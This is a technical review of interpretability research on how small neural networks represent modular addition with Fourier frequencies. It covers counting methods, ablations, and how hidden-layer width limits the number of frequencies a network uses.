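# How network width affects the number of Fourier frequencies used for modular addition

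## Modular addition, Fourier frequencies and how to count them

Modular addition is addition that wraps around to 0 at a number p, called the modulus, so every sum is between 0 and p − 1. Hours on a clock wrap around at 12, and days of the week at 7. If Sunday is day 0, then Friday is day 5, and four days after Friday is 5 + 4 = 9, which wraps around to 2, or Tuesday. In symbols, (5 + 4) mod 7 = 2.

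Researchers train small networks on modular addition because it has only p² possible inputs and the trained networks are small enough to analyse weight by weight. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, call the task the fruit fly of grokking, which is generalisation that arrives long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers repeatedly find that the trained networks' weights rise and fall periodically as the input number runs from 0 to p − 1. Some networks use about five frequencies, and others use every frequency the modulus allows. Width, the number of neurons in the hidden layer, is one possible explanation for the difference.

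### From one-hot inputs to logits

Each input number is usually encoded as a one-hot vector, a list of p entries with a 1 at the number's position and 0 elsewhere. With p = 7, the number 5 becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. Each of the m neurons in the hidden layer has one weight per position, so multiplying the one-hot vector by those weights picks out the weight for 5. The neuron adds its weight for a to its weight for b and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Most experiments use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, while much of the theory uses squaring because it simplifies the algebra. The neuron then multiplies the result by p output weights, one for each candidate answer. The logit of candidate c is the sum of all the neurons' contributions to c, and the network's answer is the candidate with the highest logit.

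The example network of Pearce and colleagues has p = 67 and m = 24, so it has 67 × 24 input weights and the same number of output weights, 3,216 in total. Some networks have separate input weights for a and b. Others put a trainable embedding before the hidden layer. This embedding is a learned table that turns each number into a vector, and all hidden neurons share the table.

### Weights as waves

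A neuron's input weights form a list of p numbers, u(0) to u(p − 1). The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a list as a constant plus a sum of waves:

u(j) = α₀ + α₁ cos(2πj/p + φ₁) + α₂ cos(2π·2j/p + φ₂) + … + α_F cos(2πFj/p + φ_F)

The wave with index k has frequency k, meaning that it repeats k times over the numbers 0 to p − 1. Its amplitude α_k is its strength, and its phase φ_k is its shift along the numbers. For an odd modulus the sum stops at F = (p − 1)/2, because at whole numbers a wave of frequency p − k takes the same values as a wave of frequency k with the sign of its phase reversed. The constant, F amplitudes and F phases total p numbers, as many as the original values, and the transform loses no information. There are 3 frequencies for a modulus of 7, 33 for 67 and 56 for 113.

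The square of an amplitude is the power at that frequency. Random starting weights have some power at every frequency. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network with p = 23 and m = 512 and found that every neuron's input and output weights ended up close to a cosine of one frequency. In *Where Do Features Come From?*, Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) saw nearly all of each neuron's power move to one frequency during training with p = 71. The weight curves stayed somewhat jagged with ReLU but became clean cosines with squaring. A neuron with nearly all its power at one frequency is called a single-frequency neuron.

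### Why a cosine finds the sum

Several single-frequency neurons that share a frequency k but differ in phase can together give candidate c a logit proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). The nonlinear function is needed because a wave in a + b requires products of waves in a and waves in b, which addition alone cannot produce.

Edelman and colleagues base their account of the task on the fact that this cosine is largest at the right answer for any nonzero k. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which means p divides k(a + b − c). If p is prime and does not divide k, it must divide a + b − c, and among the numbers 0 to p − 1 only c = (a + b) mod p satisfies that. If p is not prime, wrong answers can also get the top score. On a 12-hour clock, for example, a wave of frequency 3 repeats every four hours, so 2, 6 and 10 o'clock all get the top score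 when any one of them is right.

So one frequency is, in theory, enough for perfect accuracy. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves a stronger version of this for ReLU neurons. When the modulus is an odd prime, neurons with random phases and any prescribed nonzero frequencies give the right answer with probability tending to 1 as width grows.

With one frequency, the right answer wins only narrowly. If p = 113 and the frequency is 1, the right answer scores 1 and its two neighbours score cos(2π/113), about 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answers come close. Frequency 14 separates the neighbours well, but 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113, so the answers eight away score 0.998. Averaging the two waves helps because the wrong answers that score 0.998 on one wave score lower on the other. The best wrong answer drops to about 0.951, and the lead grows from 0.0015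 to 0.049 (this report's own arithmetic). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) states the condition in general form. A wrong answer at distance d from the right one comes close to winning only if kd/p is near a whole number for every frequency k in use, and each added frequency makes this less likely.

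### A worked case with p = 7

The correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, taken at the worst input, is the margin. In the idealised sum of cosines the score depends only on a + b − c, so every input has the same gap and there is no worst one to look for. (Papers differ here. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, report the mean gap over inputs, which can look healthy while one input is close to failing.)

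The table, calculated for this report, gives the cosine for each frequency that a modulus of 7 allows, followed by the sums divided by K, the number of frequencies in use. Dividing by K keeps the right answer's score at 1, so a wider gap cannot come merely from adding more waves.

| Distance of c from the right answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Frequencies 1 and 2, divided by 2 | All three, divided by 3 |
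|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right answer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 either way | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.200 | −0.167 |
| 2 either way | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.562 | −0.167 |
| 3 either way | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.139 | −0.167 |
| Gap to the best wrong answer | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 7/6, about 1.17 |

For Friday plus four days, frequency 1 alone gives Tuesday a score of 1 and Monday and Wednesday 0.623 each. Frequency 2 alone gives Monday and Wednesday −0.223 each, but Friday and Saturday 0.623. Averaging the scores from all three frequencies gives each of the six wrong days −1/6.

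That tie holds for every odd prime. For a wrong answer c, the p angles 2πk(a + b − c)/p for k = 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around the circle because p is prime, so their cosines sum to 0. The k = 0 term is 1, so the other terms sum to −1. Since k and p − k have equal cosines, the F distinct frequencies contribute half of that, so every wrong answer scores −1/2. The right answer scores F, and the gap between the two scores, divided by F, is p/(p − 1).

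Using all F frequencies equally gives the widest possible gap between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. For any single nonzero frequency, the cosines of the p − 1 wrong answers sum to −1, so any average of these waves gives the wrong answers a mean score of −1/(p − 1). The highest wrong score cannot be below this mean, and using all F frequencies equally makes every wrong score equal to it.

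He and colleagues show that actual networks can produce peaks that are absent from the cosine sum. Even when squaring neurons are spread evenly over all frequencies and phases, the output has two extra peaks, at 2a and 2b (mod p), each half the height of the peak at the right answer. More frequencies still help despite these peaks. He and colleagues also built networks by hand with p = 23, 128 neurons and a fixed weight scale, varying only the number of frequencies. They measured cross-entropy loss, the usual training penalty, which keeps falling as the right answer's lead grows. It averaged 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. These networks were not trained, so the results show that more frequencies allow a lower loss, but not how many frequencies training finds. The training run that Pearce and colleagues analyse ended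 with four of 33 possible frequencies (4, 5, 7 and 26).

### Three ways to count frequencies

The number of frequencies a network uses, K, depends on how one counts them, and the papers count them in at least three ways.

One way to count frequencies is to label each neuron with its dominant frequency, the one with the most power, and count the distinct labels. Pearce and colleagues group their neurons this way. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) includes a histogram of the one frequency that survives in each neuron, for a generalised form of modular addition, and the neurons are spread evenly over all the frequencies. The method is simple, but it labels every neuron, even one with a nearly flat spectrum or almost no influence on the output. Neurons with little influence can be common. In the standard network of Sager and colleagues (p =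 31, two hidden layers), about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first layer had outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average size.

A stricter method counts a frequency only if its share of spectral power exceeds a threshold. The threshold can apply to individual neurons, where one frequency must account for, say, 85% of a neuron's power, or to the frequency's strength in a whole weight matrix. The choice of threshold hardly matters when each neuron has almost all its power at one frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) describes such a network, which had 2,944 neurons and was trained to add four numbers modulo 47. Together, its neurons covered all the frequencies.

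Neurons often have power at more than one frequency. He and colleagues initialized ReLU neurons at a single frequency k and found that the input weights developed small amounts of power at 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples during training. A low cutoff counts this leakage as extra frequencies. McCracken and colleagues use a threshold count to find neurons that mix several frequencies, but they treat the resulting histograms as approximations because groups of neurons can contaminate one another's spectra through their shared embedding.

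The result also depends on the order of the numbers. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studies a transformer trained on modular multiplication, which becomes addition when the numbers are reordered by their discrete logarithms. With this reordering, 496 of 512 neurons had more than 85% of their power at one frequency, compared with none in the ordinary order. The ordinary order is the natural one for addition, so this is less of a concern here, but it shows that whether a network uses "few frequencies" depends on the choice of waves.

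The remaining method is ablation, which means removing a frequency and testing how the answers change. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this to a transformer with p = 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They applied a Fourier transform to the logits over all input pairs, then set the terms for each of the 56 frequencies to zero, one frequency at a time, and measured the loss. Ablation comes closest to what it should mean for a network to "use" a frequency, because it tests the output directly. The network's key frequencies are the ones its answers depend on.

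But ablation can mislead when a network has more frequencies than it needs. If any one frequency is removed from the three-frequency sum for p = 7, the right answer still scores highest every time, with a gap of 0.80. It scores highest even after two are removed. Someone who removed one frequency at a time and checked only accuracy would conclude that the network needs none of the three. Measuring the loss, as Nanda and colleagues did, reveals the narrower lead, and so does removing frequencies in groups.

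Their transformer also shows that different ways of counting can give different values of K for the same network. Its embedding had non-negligible strength at six frequencies, so a power count there gives K = 6. Only five of these mattered in the later layers. Ablating any of the five raised the loss significantly, while ablating any other frequency did no harm. Of the 512 neurons, 433 had over 85% of the variance in their activity explained by one of the five key frequencies. A count with that threshold would exclude the other 79 neurons, but a dominant-frequency count would still assign each of them a frequency, possibly one that plays no part in the answer.

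### Does K grow with m?

Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with one-hot inputs and squaring neurons uses every frequency if its width is at least 4(p − 1) and it reaches the largest possible margin for its weight size. McCracken and colleagues find that one-hidden-layer networks with a trainable embedding use only a handful. The question is whether the number of frequencies K grows with the width m, and if so, in which networks.

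The choice of counting method affects the answer because each method's errors can change with width. A dominant-frequency count can never exceed m, but each added neuron may receive a stray label, which pushes K up in wide networks. McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies inside neurons fade as networks get wider, so a threshold count with a low cutoff can instead inflate K mostly in narrow networks.

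## A transformer that uses five frequencies

The claim that trained networks solve modular addition with a handful of frequencies goes back to a transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed in 2023. A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, reads a sequence of symbols, turns each one into a vector with a trainable embedding, and uses a mechanism called attention to carry information between positions. Here the sequence is a, b and an equals sign, and the network outputs its logits at the equals sign.

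The network has one layer. Its embedding gives each number a vector of 128 entries, and four attention heads of size 32 combine the vectors for a and b. A hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons follows, so m = 512. This is more than the 448 neurons that the max-margin theorem of Morwani, Edelman and colleagues requires for p = 113, though their theorem covers a simpler kind of network. There are 12,769 input pairs at this modulus. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of them, about 3,800, for 40,000 passes through the data. They set weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights, to the high value of 1.

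### From two numbers to one answer

The embedding places each number on several circles. On the circle of frequency k, the number a is at the angle 2πka/p, which the embedding stores as cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). At frequency 1, the numbers 0 to 112 go around the circle in order. At frequency 14, each number is 14 places further around than the one before.

Adding a and b then means adding two angles, and two school identities do this with products. Writing w for 2πk/p:

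cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Attention supplies some of these products. Each head averages the vectors for a and b, using weights that depend on a and b. In this network the weight on a is close to one half plus a wave in a minus the same wave in b. The vectors also contain waves, so multiplying them by the weights gives products of waves. Two of the four heads produce such products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The weights of the other two heads both vary at frequency 42 but with opposite signs, so the variations cancel and together these heads only make the embedding's waves larger. The products for the other frequencies presumably form in the ReLU neurons.

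The last step compares the summed angle with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so they can serve as output weights, and the network doesn't need to multiply any more signals together. The output weights also sum the cosines for all the frequencies in use, which gives the logit of c.

The transformer uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five waves had equal strength, their average would be 1 at the right answer and 0.52 at the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 places away. The gap of 0.48 is over 300 times the gap for a single frequency and a little under half the gap for all 56.

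### Ten directions out of 512 neurons

The weights from the neurons to the logits form a 113-by-512 matrix, which could produce up to 113 independent patterns over the candidate answers. Its rank is approximately 10 because it produces only about ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from those ten patterns alone, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the original in size.

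Each of the ten patterns uses one weighted combination of the neurons' activity. If the network follows the algorithm above, each combination should be a wave in a + b. A single cosine or sine of a multiple of a + b accounts for 93% to 98% of the variance in each combination. Five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) account for 95% of the variance in the logits.

The neurons also divide into groups by frequency. The 433 neurons that fit a single key frequency well pass on almost nothing but that frequency. For example, the output weights of the 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 contain a cosine and a sine of that frequency and almost nothing else. Replacing the activity of all 433 neurons with the fitted formulas raised the loss by 3%. That test left the other 79 neurons unchanged, so it does not show that the whole network is human-readable.

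### Removing the five frequencies, and removing the rest

The ablations are stronger evidence than the fit to the weights, because a fit could miss something that the answers depend on. The intact network has a loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ on pairs it did not see in training, compared with ln 113, about 4.7, for guessing uniformly among the 113 answers.

When Nanda and colleagues kept the five key frequencies in the logits and removed the other 51, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The improvement has no practical use because the network already answered every pair correctly, but it shows that the other frequencies were adding slight noise and that the network did not need them, even slightly.

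Deleting the key frequencies and keeping the rest raises the loss instead. For four more networks with the same set-up but different random seeds, the loss after this deletion was between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than guessing. In a similar test on the main network's neurons, keeping only the ten directions that the output weights use halved the loss, and removing those ten raised it to 5.27.

### Grokking and the loss of the other frequencies

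Nanda and colleagues built this network to study grokking, and its training history is relevant to why so few frequencies remain. They divided training into three phases by applying the two deletions to copies of the network saved during training.

Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorises its training pairs and does not use the key frequencies. The key-frequency circuit forms between then and about epoch 9,400. During this period, the loss computed using only the key frequencies begins to fall, but the ordinary test loss stays high because the memorised component still interferes. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removes that component and the test loss drops suddenly. The Fourier spectra of the embedding and the output weights also become much more concentrated in this phase.

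The five frequencies are what remains after a long period of training that favours small weights. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never groks and the circuit does not appear to form. The embedding's size does not limit the network to five frequencies. Each frequency's circle takes up two dimensions, so all 56 would fit into 112 of the 128 available.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and p = 97. Of 30 seeds, 29 grokked. These fitted their training data within 250 steps but took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95% test accuracy. During the transition, the number of directions the network needed in each weight matrix to keep its outputs within 10% of their original values fell from between 27 and 53 to between 8 and 13. Networks that memorised but never generalised still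 needed two to nine times as many directions as those that grokked. The drop is therefore a feature of the generalising solution, and long training under weight decay is not enough to cause it.

### How much the number varies

Five is at the high end for this architecture. Networks trained from the four other seeds ended with 4, 3, 4 and 4 key frequencies, and the frequencies differed each time. Nanda and colleagues also varied the depth, modulus, share of pairs used for training and type of regularisation. They used the output weights to identify the key frequencies in each network that generalised, and found the following counts.

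| Networks | Runs | Frequencies available (F) | Key frequencies (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main set-up, p = 113 | 5 | 56 | 3 to 5 |
| 40% to 90% of pairs used for training | 6 | 56 | 2 to 5 |
| Two layers | 5 | 56 | 3 to 5 |
| p = 53, weight decay 5 | 5 | 26 | 3 or 4 |
| p = 109 | 5 | 54 | 4 or 5 |
| Dropout of 0.5 in place of weight decay | 3 | 56 | 5 to 7 |
| Dropout of 0.2 in place of weight decay | 3 | 56 | 8 or 9 |

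Raising the modulus from 53 to 109 roughly doubles the number of available frequencies but adds only about one to the number in use. The fraction of the data used for training has no clear effect. Only one run, trained on 80% of the data, has two key frequencies, and that count is doubtful because two cosines explain only 64% of the variance in its logits, compared with more than 90% in the other runs of that group.

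Regularisation makes the largest difference in the table. Dropout switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, so a network does better if it has spare copies of anything useful. The dropout networks have more key frequencies, and their embeddings are not sparse at all. The runs with a dropout rate of 0.2 were also the least accurate, at about 99.6%, and Nanda and colleagues suspect they were not trained for long enough.

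Other groups have found similar numbers in transformers. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, an average of 4.2 frequencies accounted for 90% of the embedding's Fourier power. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports one transformer whose five strongest frequencies accounted for 98.5% of it, though one of these was frequency 0, the constant. A run in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) had only two key frequencies, 1 and 12. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reuses a publicly released p = 113 model with five key frequencies, so that model is not a new observation. The paper also trains six new models, but it selects the five strongest frequencies in each by design, so those runs cannot show whether five is typical.

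### A recurrent network with six to eight

A network without attention can also learn a sparse solution. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained a recurrent network on addition modulo 113, again with a trainable embedding and 30% of the pairs. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a single internal state, here a list of 256 numbers. In the main run, the same six frequencies (6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54) dominated the embedding, the internal state and the output weights. The output matrix had 12 significant directions, two per frequency, as in the transformer, which had ten for its five frequencies. In further runs with 30% to 70% of the data, the network used six to eight frequencies.

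Rangamani then removed frequencies from the output weights and measured accuracy. Taking out any one of the six left accuracy between 99.4% and 100%. Removing them cumulatively gave a very different picture:

| Frequencies removed | Frequencies left | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 5 | 100% |
| 47, 29 | 4 | 100% |
| 47, 29, 54 | 3 | 87.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6 | 2 | 28.3% |
| 47, 29, 54, 6, 15 | 1 | 6.2% |
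| All six | 0 | 0.885% (chance) |

The network still works without any one of its frequencies but fails once three or four are removed. The three-frequency sum for p = 7 is redundant in the same way. The transformer may well be just as redundant, since Nanda and colleagues measured the effect of removing a single frequency by loss, not accuracy.

The last rows also show how far a trained network can fall short of the ideal algorithm. A single perfect cosine would rank the right answer first for every pair, with a lead of about 0.0015. In the trained network, the last remaining wave, at frequency 20, deviates from a pure wave by about 1.4% on Rangamani's measure, which is probably enough to outweigh that lead. Extra frequencies thus make the answer less sensitive to such errors.

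### Has anyone varied the width?

Nanda and colleagues mention varying the "depth and dimension" of their model, but their tables list no run with a different embedding size or number of neurons. Their counts therefore show that K stays small across seeds, depths and moduli at one width, but not how K changes as m grows. Comparing across papers does not help much. The recurrent network has half as many units as the transformer has neurons and uses slightly more frequencies, but the two also differ in almost every other way.

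A search found no studies, other than the work of McCracken and colleagues, that vary the number of neurons in a transformer on this task and count the frequencies. In the nearest experiment, *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) varies the embedding size in networks without attention, where a trainable embedding feeds two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. With p = 59 and the paper's usual embedding size of 128, three to five frequencies kept a strong signal in the embedding while the rest decayed almost to zero. The average number of remaining frequencies rose as the embedding size increased from 16 to 128. The hidden layers stayed at 100 neurons throughout, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of m.

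Their other experiments suggest that available space only partly explains the number of frequencies. A 128-dimensional embedding has room for all 29 frequencies at this modulus, yet no more than about five remain after training. Stronger weight decay lowered the number further. Without weight decay, every frequency remained, but the network failed to generalise. Which frequencies remain depends partly on chance, since those with a stronger signal in the random initial embedding were more likely to last (a correlation of 0.85).

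A network can also work with fewer frequencies than it has at the end of training. When Ding and colleagues deleted frequencies from a trained network, it needed three to bring the loss near zero. But when they started training with only the two strongest frequencies from an earlier run in the embedding, the network reached a loss of about 10⁻⁷ with just those two. Two frequencies picked at random were not enough, and others returned during training until at least three were present.

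Mehendale and Chopra restricted a transformer more directly by limiting the rank of its embedding, which caps the number of independent directions available without changing the number of neurons. The finished solution needs about 8 directions, but none of the five runs capped at 16 grokked, while four of the five capped at 24 did. A transformer may therefore need more directions during training than its final frequencies use, so a narrow network's failure to learn does not prove that the solution was too large to fit.

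The paper also includes a comparison that is evidence against width being the sole explanation. A network with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, a quarter as many as the transformer, needed about 45 of the 48 available frequencies to account for 99% of its first-layer power. This is roughly ten times as many frequencies as the transformer used, although the two counts use different cutoffs and the smaller network was trained on a squared-error loss, which is lowest when the network reproduces every frequency in the target.

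## Narrow networks and the number of neurons one frequency needs

The transformer had far more neurons than its five frequencies required, but in a small network, width can limit the number of frequencies. If each frequency needs q neurons of its own, a layer of m neurons can support at most m/q frequencies well. If q = 8, 24 neurons are enough for three frequencies. The value of q depends on what a single neuron can compute.

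### What one squaring neuron computes

Take a squaring neuron whose weights are all waves of frequency k, and write A = 2πka/p + φ_a, B = 2πkb/p + φ_b and C = 2πkc/p + φ_c. Its contribution to the logit of candidate c is

(cos A + cos B)² cos C

One such neuron can't do modular addition on its own. The square is never negative, so it only changes the amplitude of the output wave cos C, and the same candidate answer ranks first whatever a and b are.

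Multiplying out the square gives cos²A + cos²B + 2 cos A cos B. The identities cos²A = ½ + ½ cos 2A and 2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) turn this into a constant plus four waves. Multiplying by cos C turns the constant into one wave and each of the four waves into two, which makes nine in all. The table lists the nine waves and the phase that remains in each when the output phase is φ_c = φ_a + φ_b.

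| Wave | Strength | Remaining phase | Remaining phase if φ_a = φ_b = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(A + B − C) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| cos(A + B + C) | 1/2 | 2φ_a + 2φ_b | 4φ |
| cos(A − B + C) | 1/2 | 2φ_a | 2φ |
| cos(A − B − C) | 1/2 | −2φ_b | −2φ |
| cos(2A − C) | 1/4 | φ_a − φ_b | 0 |
| cos(2B − C) | 1/4 | φ_b − φ_a | 0 |
| cos(2A + C) | 1/4 | 3φ_a + φ_b | 4φ |
| cos(2B + C) | 1/4 | φ_a + 3φ_b | 4φ |
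| cos C | 1 | φ_a + φ_b | 2φ |

The wave in the top row is the useful one. Its phases cancel, so it equals cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) in every neuron of that frequency, and adding neurons makes it stronger. A wave whose phases do not cancel is shifted differently in each neuron, and its copies sum to zero if the shifts are evenly spaced around the circle.

### Three, five, six or eight neurons

In the networks of Pearce and colleagues at Google's PAIR research group, a and b share their input weights, so the two input phases are equal. The output phase advances twice as fast as the input phase from one neuron to the next. Pearce and colleagues prove that the waves with remaining phases 2φ and 4φ cancel when five or more squaring neurons have evenly spaced phases.

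The same sums also vanish for three neurons, but not for four. With input phases of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the doubled output phases are all 0 or 180 degrees, so every output wave is plus or minus the same cosine. That cosine has equal values at c and −c, so the network gives a + b and −(a + b) the same logit.

Three is also the minimum number of neurons per frequency when each neuron carries only one frequency. The logits for that frequency depend on a two-dimensional vector, which should point to the answer's position on the circle. Squaring and ReLU neurons never have negative activations, so each can push the vector in only one direction. Two neurons can therefore produce only vectors that lie between their two directions, but three neurons whose directions are spread around the circle can point the vector at any answer.

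Shared input weights have a cost, because the waves cos(2A − C) and cos(2B − C) keep no phase and no choice of phases removes them. They produce the half-height peaks at 2a and 2b that He and colleagues describe. For a single frequency they combine with the useful wave into

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The factor in front doesn't depend on c, so the correct answer still scores highest, but for some pairs its lead is very small. At p = 67 and k = 1, the factor falls from 1 when a = b to 0.00055 when a and b are 33 apart, which reduces a lead of 0.0044 to about 0.0000024. For the same pair at frequency 2, the factor is 0.998. A second frequency can therefore increase the lead for pairs where the first gives only a small one, as well as help separate the correct answer from nearby wrong answers.

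With separate input weights for a and b, a network can cancel all eight unwanted waves, but it needs more neurons. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proves that six squaring neurons are enough to reach the lowest loss that one frequency allows. In one arrangement that works, the phase for a increases by 60 degrees and the phase for b by 240 degrees from each neuron to the next.

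Constructions with eight neurons per frequency are easier to follow. Since (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy, a pair of squaring neurons with opposite output weights computes a product. The angle-addition identities for cos(A + B) and sin(A + B) contain four products in total, which take eight neurons to compute this way. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) build a network from such pairs. The max-margin theorem in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) relies on a network of 4(p − 1) neurons, which is also eight for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

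Mohamadi and colleagues use 8p neurons in total, twice as many, because they include every index k from 0 to p − 1, which counts each frequency twice, as k and as p − k. Choosing the highest logit requires only one of the two and does not require the constant k = 0, so the total can be reduced to 4(p − 1). The networks they trained had width 4p and generalised once they had enough data.

The table converts these figures into limits. The 24-neuron column matches the width of the PAIR example network.

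| Construction | Neurons per frequency (q) | Neurons for all 56 frequencies at p = 113 | Frequencies that 24 neurons can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared input weights, squaring, minimum | 3 | 168 | 8 |
| Pearce and colleagues, trained ReLU model | 5 | 280 | 4 |
| Kunin and colleagues | 6 | 336 | 4 |
| Morwani and colleagues | 8 | 448 | 3 |
| Mohamadi and colleagues, with each frequency counted twice | 16 | 896, plus 8 for the constant | 1 |

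Some rows set a stricter requirement than others. Mohamadi and colleagues require the network to output exactly p at the right answer and 0 at every other candidate, a target that contains every frequency. The three neurons only have to give the right answer the highest output, by any margin.

The limit also assumes that each neuron represents only one frequency. Mehendale and Chopra's 128-neuron network had only about 2.8 neurons for each of its roughly 45 frequencies, fewer than the minimum for single-frequency neurons. Some neurons must therefore have represented more than one frequency, or some frequencies were too weak or incomplete to determine the sum by themselves.

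Width sets a maximum on the number of frequencies a network can use, but extra neurons can be copies of existing ones instead of adding new frequencies. Mohamadi and colleagues use extra width to make r copies of their set of neurons, with every weight divided by the cube root of r. This divides each neuron's output by r, since the input weights enter squared and the output weights once. The r copies together therefore compute what the original set computed.

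### The PAIR models, with and without a built-in circle

The five-neuron figure comes from a ReLU model that Pearce and colleagues trained with a fixed embedding, which placed each number n from 0 to 66 on a circle at (cos(2πn/67), sin(2πn/67)). The model had to learn only the weights into and out of the hidden layer, which total 20 parameters with five neurons. After training, it answered every pair correctly.

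The five neurons ended up with roughly equal weights, and their input phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. From one neuron to the next, the output phase advanced twice as far as the input phase, as the expansion requires. Joining the neurons' output positions in order draws a five-pointed star.

The trained model did slightly better than an idealized version with exactly even phases. With even phases, squaring neurons give the right answer for every pair of inputs, but ReLU neurons leave small errors. These errors can change the result because neighbouring answers are only 1/67 of a turn apart. The figure of five neurons per frequency therefore applies only to modulus 67 and ReLU.

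Without the built-in circle, the task was harder to learn. Pearce and colleagues report that their 24-neuron network with one-hot inputs did not generalise when they trained its two weight matrices directly, even with weight decay. It generalised only when they wrote at least one matrix as a product of two factors, one of them an embedding. They noticed that the generalising solution was sparse in frequency but had large weights once they multiplied the factors together, so weight decay on the full matrices may have pushed training away from it.

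Not all one-hot networks fail this way. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that one-hot networks with 2,000 neurons and p = 113 generalised well under suitable weight decay, with either squaring or ReLU. Those networks were trained on 80% of the pairs and were over 80 times as wide, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

The 24-neuron model that did generalise had four frequencies, with an average of six neurons each. Four is about the most that 24 neurons can support if each frequency needs five or six. Within each frequency, Pearce and colleagues found the same star shapes as in the five-neuron model. The neurons at frequency 7 formed their star late in training, after a short plateau at about step 45,000. Their phases moved into place, their output came closer to a pure wave, and the test loss fell. A frequency can thus be present in the weights well before its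 neurons are arranged to use it properly.

Width may well have limited this model to four frequencies, but it does not explain the number of frequencies in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues. If each frequency needs eight neurons, that transformer's 512 neurons are enough for 64 frequencies, more than the 56 that exist.

### Neurons with random phases

Carefully chosen phases keep q small, but a network with enough neurons can also work without them. The proposition in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* about ReLU neurons with random phases applies even when every neuron has the same frequency.

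The proof averages over the random phases. The unwanted waves average to zero, and what remains of a neuron's contribution to candidate c is

(4/(3π²)) · cos(2πk(c − a − b)/p)

The factor in front is about 0.135. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance of a wrong answer for a given input pair is at most

2p · exp(−mΔ²/72), where Δ = (4/(3π²)) · (1 − cos(2π/p))

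As m grows this tends to zero, so high accuracy alone does not require many frequencies, however wide the network is.

The bound is informative only when it falls below 1, which takes more than about 73,000 neurons at p = 7 and more than about nine billion at p = 113. The true requirement is surely much smaller. The proof bounds the error of each logit separately, although neighbouring candidates have nearly equal errors, which mostly cancel when the network compares them. The bound also uses the smallest lead that any single frequency could have, whichever frequencies the network contains. It doesn't account for a second or third frequency, so it can't show how much they would reduce the number of neurons needed.

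The proposition also concerns weights that someone has set by hand. It leaves open whether training would ever arrive at a single frequency.

### Learning frequencies until the neurons run out

Kunin and colleagues describe how squaring networks learn frequencies when they start with very small weights and are trained to minimise squared error. A neuron is dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output, and active once they are large enough. Each dormant neuron turns towards the pattern that best matches the network's current error, and it grows faster the better the match. When one becomes active, all the active neurons adjust together until the loss stops falling. The remaining dormant neurons continue this process on the error that is left. The loss therefore falls in steps, with a plateau before each drop.

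Kunin and colleagues prove that, in modular addition, a dormant neuron best matches the remaining error when its weights are cosines at the strongest frequency in that error. Once six or more neurons have fitted that frequency properly, the error no longer contains it. Groups of neurons at different frequencies do not interfere, so the next group can fit the next-strongest frequency.

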